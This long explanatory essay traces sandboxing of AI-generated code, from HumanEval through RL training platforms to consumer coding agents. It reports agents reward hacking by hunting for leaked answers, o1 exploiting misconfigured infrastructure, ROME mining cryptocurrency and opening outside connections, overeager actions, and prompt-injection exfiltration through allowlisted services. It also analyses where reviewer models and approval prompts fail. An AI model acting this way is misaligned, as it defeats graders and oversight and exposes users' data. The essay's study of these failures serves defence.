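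The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all 200 attempts at a problem come from the same model and prompt. If a description misleads the model into deleting a file, it may do so in many of the attempts. In an extreme case, each problem would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making all 200 programs harmful and would otherwise produce no harmful programs. The average rate of harm per run would be the same, but the chance of any harm on HumanEval would fall from 96% to about 1.6%. Any harm that did occur, though, would involve at least 200 runs. The real pattern is probably somewhere between this case and full independence.

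These figures estimate how often a program would do harm if run without a sandbox. They don't estimate how often harm would get past a sandbox, which depends on what the program attempts.

Reading the programs before running them is hardly practical at this scale. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to read 32,800 of them. The sample output in OpenAI's instructions shows a computer testing the same number in 16 minutes and 11 seconds. OpenAI did grade its models' English descriptions of code by hand, because unit tests can't check them, but this took so long that the team graded only ten per problem, or 1,640 in all. OpenAI advised that qualified people review Codex's code before running it "absent appropriate precautions", and it used the sandbox as the precaution in its own tests.

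### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the problems and the code for running the tests as *human-eval*, but did not include a sandbox. In the instructions, OpenAI warns that the program exists to run untrusted code from models and strongly encourages users not to run it outside "a robust security sandbox". OpenAI also commented out the line that runs the generated code, so users have to enable it themselves, and placed the warning directly above it.

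The released code runs each program in a separate process and a temporary folder, and by default stops it after three seconds. It also disables many of Python's functions for deleting or renaming files, ending other processes and starting new programs. These restrictions are meant to keep faulty code from disrupting the tests, and OpenAI labels them "NOT a security sandbox". They don't limit network access, and memory limits are optional.

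The code comes with some example programs that should fail, which show what the guard is for. One tries to run a command that deletes a folder, another sleeps for ten seconds, and a third waits for a person to type a number. Noah Shinn copied these files into the code for Reflexion, a programming agent from 2023, and told users not to run the agent in an insecure environment because nothing checks the code it writes before running it.

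The disabled line makes it hard to run the code without seeing the warning. But users can enable the line in a few seconds whether or not they have built a sandbox, while building something like OpenAI's gVisor and firewall setup requires an engineer with the right skills. OpenAI used the same approach in *human-eval-infilling*, a set of tests in which a model fills in a gap in a program.

Other projects adapted OpenAI's code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used it in *code eval*, which has a prominent warning about untrusted code. The line that runs the program is already active in Hugging Face's version, so users don't have to edit the file to enable it. EvalScope, a more recent testing tool, runs HumanEval programs on the user's own machine by default, although its documentation strongly recommends a sandbox.

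### DasSarma's criticism

By early 2022 other research groups were using HumanEval too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), for example, used it for every model in its comparison. On 31 March that year Nova DasSarma, the lead systems architect at Anthropic, recorded an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. She called the HumanEval environment "sort of an industry standard" and said that the sandboxing around it was often "pretty subpar". She was most immediately concerned about a code model that Salesforce, a business software company, had released the day before. She said Salesforce had used the environment as part of training.

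DasSarma did not name a badly protected laboratory or describe an accident, so the interview is better evidence of a security specialist's worries than of how common the problem was. The criticism also applies more to the released code than to OpenAI's own setup, which ran tests behind gVisor and a firewall. Other users received a warning and had to supply their own protection, and EvalScope's default suggests that some would not.

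She was particularly opposed to letting a new model run arbitrary code with network access. She feared that the code might give the model abilities its developers did not want it to have, such as launching copies of itself or helpers elsewhere. This goes further than OpenAI's comment about destructive mistakes, since it assumes the model might gain from getting its code out of the sandbox.

Even so, DasSarma saw sandboxing as a largely familiar remedy. She compared confining a model's code to preventing people inside an organisation from running things they shouldn't, and said there were lessons to learn from traditional information security. One lesson she discussed is that stronger protection makes a system harder to use. Programmers in highly secure government facilities, for instance, need copies of documentation and package collections inside the building. HumanEval's programs need no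 outside resources, so convenience is a poor reason to leave the network open.

DasSarma said that Anthropic had worked on better sandboxing for HumanEval and might help make it easier for others. *SandboxEval* (2025) later presented a handmade set of tests for environments that run model-written code. When its developers tried the tests on a working cloud system, they found areas that needed further investigation, so even a team that has set up a sandbox may be wrong about what the settings do.

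### The 2022 hazard analysis

OpenAI published the hazard analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues in July 2022. A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, rates how severe and how likely each one is, and proposes controls. The hazards in this one range from biased code to job losses. One of the security risks is that Codex might suggest malicious or vulnerable code that compromises the application under development or the system it runs on.

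Yet the analysis never mentions sandboxing. Its controls, which act on the model's text or on the person reading it, include documentation of the model's limits, caps on how much a customer can request, filters on the output and automatic checks of the code for known flaws. The user interface could also highlight generated code or pause between suggestions, so that programmers stay alert and reject bad ones.

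In one worked example, a programmer's code contains a bug and Codex adds more, making the finished software unsafe for its users. Khlaaf and colleagues rate the harm as critical and its likelihood as probable, a combination their scale classes as unacceptable. With code checks, targeted training and documentation, they lower the likelihood to occasional, which makes the risk "undesirable" and leaves managers to decide whether to accept it. A sandbox during testing would not have changed that rating much, because the harm occurs when people use the software outside the sandbox.

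A sandbox would help more with code that damages the programmer's own machine, so its omission from the new analysis matters here. The reason was probably scope, since all five authors had also worked on the 2021 paper and the new analysis considered Codex as an online service. The service returned text, which customers could choose to run on their own computers. OpenAI had isolated the programs it ran itself, but its plan for customers relied on them to read the code before running it.

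## 2023–2025: models that work and train inside the sandbox

In 2021 OpenAI ran each of Codex's programs once, briefly, and kept only the test result. From 2023 developers increasingly gave models a whole machine to work in, with a command line, persistent files and usually some way to install software. SWE-bench, a benchmark first released that year, is typical of the new work. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a report of a problem in it, and the grader runs the project's tests to check the fix. The agent may have to read dozens of files and run the program many times before changing any code.

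Companies that train models in such sandboxes have published the most detailed accounts of them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese company DeepSeek has used for its models since V3.2, released in 2025. In a sample of 30,000 containers, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes, compared with a default time limit of three seconds in OpenAI's HumanEval code. About one in a hundred containers lasted more than three hours.

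### What each new ability exposes

A command line lets an agent run any program on the machine, including ones the task's designers didn't anticipate. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent's ordinary text search triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent started a command whose output never ended, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of it. Huang and colleagues found no intent to do damage in either case. Because containers share a kernel, such a crash can also stop other agents' work. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts another kernel between them and the physical computer.

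An agent needs its files to persist inside the sandbox so that it can build on its earlier steps, whereas OpenAI's 2021 sandbox was meant to stop programs from leaving anything behind on the host. Files left in the sandbox before the agent starts also persist. DeepSeek has agents build many of its training tasks by setting up a machine and saving its disk, and the agent that builds a task can easily leave the answer on the disk. DeepSeek therefore gives builders and solvers separate accounts and removes leftover data before saving.

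An agent needs outside access to install packages. DeepSeek sets this access for each task, for instance allowing the main Python package collection but not the JavaScript one. Even narrow permissions sometimes allowed too much, because some agents used package services to find existing code that did what the task asked them to write. A package service shared by many sandboxes is also a target for attacks, and OpenAI's was involved in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

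Longer tasks also changed where the harness runs. DeepSeek used to keep it on the machines with the GPUs, the chips that run and train models, and lost it whenever another job took over those machines. Since V4.1, the harness has run in the agent's sandbox, under the control of a separate container. This lets a long task survive an interruption, but the model's code now shares a sandbox with the software that runs its tools. The GPU servers remain on a separate network, which the sandboxes can reach only through one gateway. Anthropic did the opposite and moved its harness out of the container that held the model's code.

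### How tests change the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this for coding.

The trainer, the software in charge of the process, starts a sandbox containing the project as it was before anyone fixed the problem. The model reads the report, runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts a patch, a record of the changes to the project's files, and applies it to a fresh copy of the project in another sandbox. It runs the tests there and turns the result into a number, the reward. The trainer then deletes both sandboxes and uses the reward to update the model's weights. Amazon's training runs used about 26,000 sandboxes each on average.

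The update follows a method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt with the rest of its group. For an attempt with reward r, it calculates

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The trainer then makes actions more likely if they came from an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If two attempts pass, each gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one passes, it gets about 2.65. If all eight fail, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the task.

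The formula does not account for how an attempt passed. An agent that finds the answer in a forgotten log file gets the same advantage as one that fixes the bug, and training makes all the steps that led to the log file more likely. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Training reinforces it most on tasks the model cannot otherwise solve, because an attempt gets the largest advantage when it is the only one that passes. A leaked answer makes a test score unreliable, and during training it can also make the model more inclined to look for leaked answers in later tasks, a concern behind Anthropic's 2026 study of flawed training environments.

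### Protecting the grader

A training sandbox therefore has to keep the agent away from the tests, the answers and the score. Amazon does part of this by grading in a separate sandbox, so nothing the agent left running on its own machine carries over. The trainer also restores the official tests and discards any changes to the files that configure them, because an earlier agent had bypassed tests that way.

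Separation fails if other programs can reach the grading sandbox. Amazon's engineers had blocked outgoing traffic from sandboxes but had not restricted incoming connections, and they found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside them. A program with that access to a grading sandbox could change the files there and therefore the reward. The engineers now require a secret token for each sandbox. In another check, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could still reach it, because the software that read the label had not installed the rules that block access.

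In *sandbox network isolation*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly advises users of its testing software to disable networking on any service that holds a scorer or hidden tests. A trusted program outside METR's sandbox makes all calls to the model, so the agent's environment doesn't hold the credentials for them.

Huang and colleagues report that agents on DeepSeek's platform searched its files and internal channels for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access to these, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. DeepSeek now limits which files, channels and outside addresses each sandbox can use, even for programs with administrator rights inside it. Huang and colleagues evaluate the platform's speed and memory use, but they don't report how often agents cheated or whether these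 limits reduced cheating. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on a later model, lists the containment of misbehavior by increasingly capable agents among the main bottlenecks in training.

A grader can also be wrong when nobody cheats. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 500 SWE-bench tasks under different conditions, and 15 got inconsistent verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Stricter egress control can therefore make a correct answer fail, and the model then learns from the wrong verdict. In two other tasks, a patch that changed nothing passed. Amazon now checks before training that each task's reference solution passes and an empty patch fails.

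It is less clear whether better-protected grading produces a better model. Amazon compared six pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run used a package of changes that included these checks, authentication and reused grading sandboxes. The models trained with the changes scored 2.33 percentage points lower on new tasks. The package also removed three training tasks and made many gradings wait for a free sandbox, so it is unclear which change, if any, was responsible.

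### The o1 and ROME cases

OpenAI's 2024 system card (safety report) for its o1 model describes a security test in which the machine o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model instead obtained the answer through a misconfigured part of the test's infrastructure.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports behavior that, by contrast, did not help complete the task. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an open-source agent, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used GPUs meant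 for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, which the team considered the most striking case. No prompt had asked for either action.

The firewall records match the training logs, which is good evidence that the agent's code made connections the sandbox should have blocked. The cause is much less certain. The team describes the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, but mining does not help a program pass its tests, so the reward doesn't obviously explain it. The team reports no comparison with the model before this training, and does not give dates or the number of runs affected. It responded by writing training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent completing them safely.

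### What stronger isolation costs

Giving every agent its own virtual machine would be one response to such cases, but this takes time and memory, and a training job on DeepSeek's platform may need 32,000 sandboxes at once.

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary Docker containers. Starting and stopping a sandbox took about 10% longer with gVisor. Opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long, because gVisor's Sentry had to open it through a separate helper process. Importing a Python package, which involves many files, usually took two to four times as long. Keeping the packages in gVisor's own in-memory file system cut import times by 40% to 70%.

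Anthropic's guide gives nearly the same factors for system calls and file access, but gVisor has changed since 2019. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a new way of intercepting system calls and recommended it for better performance. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes overhead inherent in the design, such as the extra layer of software, from overhead due to less mature code, which gVisor's developers expect to reduce. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead at 20–40% for reading files in sequence and 2–5 milliseconds for opening a network connection. Reading files in sequence is a less demanding test than opening many files, so the 20–40% figure doesn't show that the earlier problem has been fixed.

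Firecracker starts quickly because it simulates very little hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in Firecracker, cites the 2020 Firecracker paper for start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Newer measurements include more of the steps a developer has to wait for.

| Measurement | Container | gVisor | Small virtual machine | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
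| Start and stop, 2019 | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – | Young and colleagues |
| Simple system call, 2019 | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs | – | Young and colleagues |
| Open and close a host file, 2019 | 2.4 µs | 518 µs | – | Young and colleagues |
| Create one sandbox, 2026 | 1.45–2.46 s | – | 0.08 s | Yan and colleagues |
| Sandboxes on one machine, 2026 | At least 3,200 | – | At least 800 | Huang and colleagues |

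The virtual machine in the fourth row started faster than the containers because the software restored it from a snapshot taken after booting. It was also smaller, and the containers had to go through Kubernetes. When Amazon's engineers asked the same system for 10,000 sandboxes at once, it delivered fewer than nine in ten, although they say they may not have set it up well. By contrast, *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports that a Docker container started in 381 milliseconds and that the virtual machine Moore and Zenla's own company sells took 740 milliseconds longer.

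A one-second start-up delay hardly matters for a long task, but it matters more for a short script. *Sandlock* objects on these grounds to using containers and small virtual machines for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) reduced the start-up time to a few milliseconds by moving file and network functions into a second virtual machine that one customer's programs share. Developers have to recompile their programs for Nanvix, which makes it a poor fit for an agent that installs ready-made packages as it works.

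Copying software into the sandbox often takes longer than setting up the isolation. At Amazon, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine first had to download the task's files and 4.1 seconds when it already had them. DeepSeek found that its containers read only 4–13% of the files they came with. Its engineers fetched files only when a program first needed them, which cut the time for a job of 8,192 containers from more than an hour to about 35 minutes. *Readie* (2026) describes a service that starts scripts from snapshots with the packages they are likely to need already in memory. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses a prepared copy of the project and its packages instead of containers, which greatly shortened the preparation for each training step.

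A slower sandbox delays an agent more when the agent spends more of its time running tools. If tools account for a fraction f of a task's time and isolation makes them take s times as long, the whole task takes 1 − f + fs times as long. *ParaCell* (2026), a design for more secure containers, uses an estimate of 40% for f, so doubling the tools' running time would make the task 40% longer. In Amazon's training runs, the sandbox spent 74–91% of its life waiting for the model, so the same slowdown would add at most 26%.

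Many sandboxes fit on one machine because they spend so much time waiting. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time requested for them. Memory is harder to share because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and running programs there. A virtual machine also keeps its own copies of files that the host has already loaded. DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by having virtual machines share those copies. Cloud companies avoid sharing memory between customers because of side channels, but this is less of a concern for DeepSeek because all the sandboxes are its own.

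Crowding can affect the score too. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that try to speed up programs and judge their progress by timing the programs. On a crowded machine, a good change can look like a bad one, and rewards shifted both up and down. Lampson's covert channel relied on the same kind of slowdown. Li and colleagues' system holds back the model's next command until the machine has room, and the agent sees the delay as a slow model response.

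The financial pressure to put many sandboxes on each machine depends on the cost of the model. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI models on a set of command-line tasks and found that sandboxes made up 16–74% of the total cost. In Amazon's training runs, Yan and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes at 1.7–4.0% of the cost of the GPUs. Stronger isolation would presumably add little to the total there. Even so, Amazon uses ordinary containers with a shared kernel. Its engineers point out that Firecracker needs either whole physical machines or virtual machines that can run others inside them, and that gVisor only partly supports the software they use to block outgoing traffic. They do not claim that their setup would stop a malicious program from attacking other sandboxes on the same machine.

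### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

UK AISI released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 for people who test models and must decide how to sandbox each new test. UK AISI had found existing sandboxes too limited for agents. Some, for example, could run Python safely but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system.

The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect. One uses Docker to run a few containers together and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes for larger environments, and starts and stops containers as demand changes. The third is for high-risk tests and runs virtual machines through a program called Proxmox.

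An accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes (tooling, host and network) to help testers decide how much of each they need. A question-and-answer test may need no tools, in which case the model cannot run code to escape. A hacking test needs a command line and practice machines to attack, so it requires strong host isolation and a network that reaches only those machines.

A virtual machine with open internet access has good host isolation, but it would not have stopped ROME's connection to an outside address. The axes cover the grader less thoroughly. A tester could do well on all three and still leave the answers in a folder the agent is allowed to read, so METR's advice about scorers and hidden tests is a useful addition.

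UK AISI helped its American counterpart CAISI, the testing organization Apollo Research, and METR adopt the toolkit. UK AISI was already running tests that asked agents to escape, and was looking into defenses against a model that might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

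## 2025–2026: sandboxes in coding products and where they failed

Testers such as those at UK AISI start with an empty machine and copy in what each task needs. Many programmers, though, want an agent that works on their own computer, where their projects already are. Companies that sell coding agents therefore had to build sandboxes for computers that nobody had set up for sandboxing.

### Why a user's own computer is harder

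On a personal computer, the files an agent needs are stored alongside files it must not touch. A project folder may be in the same home folder as tax records and the keys to an employer's servers. The project itself may contain a database password that the program needs to run.

Common programming tools may need to write outside the project folder, which makes it hard to limit the agent to that folder. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives kubectl, terraform and npm as examples and explains how users can open extra folders for them. Each extra folder can weaken the sandbox without the user noticing, for instance if it holds programs that the user later runs with full rights.

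On a laptop, other programs also use the agent's files. A code editor or version control program may read a file and act on it as soon as the agent saves it, whereas on a server, usually nothing outside the container uses the files until someone copies them out.

### Anthropic's three designs

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the container's files last for only one session. The code can read and write files in the container but cannot reach the user's disk. Its network access depends on the account's settings, and Enterprise accounts have none by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. This setup poses little risk to the user, but it also prevents Claude from working on a project in place or keeping a workspace between sessions.

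Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. At launch, it relied mainly on the user's approval for protection. Claude could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were programmers, who can read a shell command and already install strangers' packages several times a week. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs that users were tiring of the approval prompts.

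In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that relies on the operating system's process restrictions. Commands inside it mostly run without permission prompts. They can read nearly the whole computer, write only in the current folder and contact only approved domains. If a command tries to contact a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow it once or permanently.

Several gaps in Claude Code's sandbox come from choices about convenience. The sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's later documentation. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. A user who wants to keep Claude out of a folder of medical records must therefore block both the sandboxed commands and the file-reading tool from it. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude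 Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Users can turn this option off. If they leave it on, one careless click can run a command without a sandbox.

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic concluded that they should not have to judge them. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic mounted Claude's settings folder and a folder that the user chose, and intended the rest of the host to be hidden from the agent. Users can make their folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Credentials stay in the host's password store, and an allowlist restricts outgoing traffic. In this first version, no program outside the virtual machine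 could grant an exception, even if the user was tired or an instruction was persuasive.

If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped entirely, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the harness out of the virtual machine and onto the host, leaving only code execution inside. It judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits any code that Claude writes. But the harness also reads and edits files and fetches web pages, and it now does so directly on the host. Permission software in the application, rather than the virtual machine, limits those actions.

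Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork from the user's computer to its own servers. New tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run there in temporary sandboxes since 6 October 2026, and local sessions continue only in existing installations. All traffic from these sandboxes goes through a proxy that the code running in them cannot reconfigure. The agent reaches files on the user's computer through a desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected.

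This strongly isolates the code Claude runs from the user's other files, but the connected folders are about as exposed to Claude's mistakes as before. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does".

### The defaults of Codex and Gemini CLI

OpenAI ships Codex with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI, in the usual mode on a user's computer, Codex can read files without asking, and can also edit files and run commands in the current folder. It must ask before it edits anything elsewhere or uses the network. A few folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one where Git, the most common version control program, keeps its records and settings, probably because programs outside the sandbox act on what those folders contain. OpenAI recommends a read-only mode for projects without version control, where bad edits are harder to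 undo.

Network access in Codex is off by default. Codex has a proxy that can limit traffic to listed destinations, but the proxy is also off by default, so a user who changes only the network setting opens every destination. Web search is a separate tool. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which gives strangers fewer chances to plant an instruction on a page the agent is about to read.

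OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages and may hold secrets such as access keys. OpenAI removes these secrets before the agent starts, whereas on a laptop there is no comparable point at which everything secret can be removed. The agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, runs without a sandbox unless the user turns one on. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the default profile on a Mac then allows writing only inside the project folder but permits broad reading and network access. Google also offers stricter profiles, containers and, on Linux, gVisor, which it calls the strongest isolation available. Gemini CLI doesn't detect gVisor automatically, so the user has to select it by name.

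Google ended Gemini CLI service for individual consumers on 18 June 2026 and directed them to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Businesses and paying API customers kept access (Google, 2026).

| Product | Sandbox on by default | Reading | Writing | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | Yes | The session's container | The session's container | Depends on account; off by default for Enterprise |
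| Claude Code | No | Nearly the whole computer | Current folder | Approved domains |
| Cowork, local sessions | Yes | Connected folders | Connected folders, if the user allows it | Approved domains |
| Codex on a user's computer | Yes | No approval needed | Current and temporary folders, with some parts protected | Off |
| Gemini CLI on a Mac | No | Broad | Project folder | Open |

The three command-line products restrict writing much more than reading, so they rely mostly on their network rules to keep private files private. They differ most in those rules.

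### Asking the user

When a sandbox is off, or a command needs to leave it, the remaining safeguard is often a prompt that asks the user for permission. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts in Claude Code. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

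A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous command, a user who rejects only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything. Telemetry records the click, but not whether the user read the command or whether approving it was a mistake.

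An Anthropic experiment fills some of this gap. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The drop over a session also fits the idea that the prompts themselves wear people out.

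Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts without giving up all protection, because a command that cannot leave its limits needs less supervision. When Anthropic released its sandboxing feature, it reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't measure accidents, and the projects and settings of Anthropic's staff may be unlike a customer's. Fewer prompts would also improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully. The experiment gives some reason to expect this, but the 84% figure can't confirm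 it.

### Replacing the user with a second model

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which another model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a compromise between frequent permission prompts and none.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review process. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. (Allowing these edits assumes that a project file is harmless until someone chooses to run it, which is less certain when other programs read the same folder.) For a shell command or web request, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it decides again with written reasoning, and the second decision is final. If that decision is also to block, Claude receives the refusal and may try a safer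 way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs so that an instruction planted in a web page does not reach the reviewer directly.

Auto mode mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behavior, in which Claude tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

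Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of real overeager actions, which is why the company says auto mode catches about 83%. There were only 52 such actions, so the reviewer missed about nine, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

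In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and Claude might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

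Auto mode still did far better than people in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 89% of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding a tester behind the automatic check would still have let 110 through. These commands were chosen to be plainly dangerous, so the 83% from real sessions is probably the better guide to everyday work, despite the small sample.

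Attackers can also look for the reviewer's weak points. When Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, the reviewer at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate fell to 7% on a set of attacks that included some Anthropic had never seen.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tried in auto mode. In Codex's comparable mode, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so the result reflects how Anthropic trained the models much more than what auto mode adds.

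### The limits of company telemetry

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Telemetry suits this sort of count, and no outside researcher could collect so many real sessions, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Neither percentage includes harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

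The last gap, and perhaps the most serious, is that logs may not reveal a leak. Anthropic's engineers point out that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through a route it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The number of leaks a company has noticed is therefore a poor guide to how many occurred. Customers may have even less information. Codex, for example, exports activity logs to a company's own monitoring system only if the company turns that feature on.

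On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves. A new user who keeps the default settings therefore relies on auto mode's reviewer, which misses some dangerous actions, without a sandbox to contain them. These defaults fit poorly with Anthropic's advice to developers to contain an agent's environment first and steer the model second. Its engineers also describe auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. Anthropic probably chose these defaults for convenience, since it says a sandbox takes more upkeep and must be configured for each new tool.

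### Failures in Claude Code

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three were in the code that runs at startup. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it read and acted on material from the folder before asking. A programmer who opened a stranger's project just to look it over could therefore run the stranger's commands without meaning to.

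The sandbox could not reliably prevent this, because it covers the shell commands Claude runs but not everything Claude Code itself starts. Anthropic changed the software to wait for the user's consent. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

In the phishing exercise of February 2026, 24 of 25 runs sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, though no component broke. The employee was allowed to start the agent, and the agent had access to everything it used. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. The 24 runs all used one prompt that a researcher had written for the exercise, so they don't show how often Claude would obey such prompts in general or how often employees would fall for them.

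By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the folder where these credentials are usually stored, unless someone has blocked access to it. In the exercise, only the network rule could then have prevented the commands from sending the credentials out, and by default the user can approve a new destination when Claude Code asks. An employee who had already started the agent because of the message might well have approved that too. A company can close this gap by setting the allowlist centrally, which makes Claude Code refuse other domains without asking.

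Anthropic's staff later shared the prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### What an allowlist entry permits

In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a way to leak data from Cowork, as Willison noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). The fault was in the egress proxy Anthropic had built to enforce Cowork's allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to reach the model, but that service also stores files for anyone with an account. In the disclosed case, planted instructions led Claude to send files from the user's folder to an account the attacker controlled. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

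Anthropic's engineers now prefer to think of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function a service offers, whereas the company had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places. GitHub is a common example. An agent may need it to read documentation and download code, but anyone can also publish there, so Claude Code's documentation warns that allowing all of GitHub can let data leave the sandbox. The owner of an approved service may also add new functions at any time, and the user's existing approval will cover them.

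A narrower rule has to consider what a request does and on whose behalf. Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token. Anthropic put it there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

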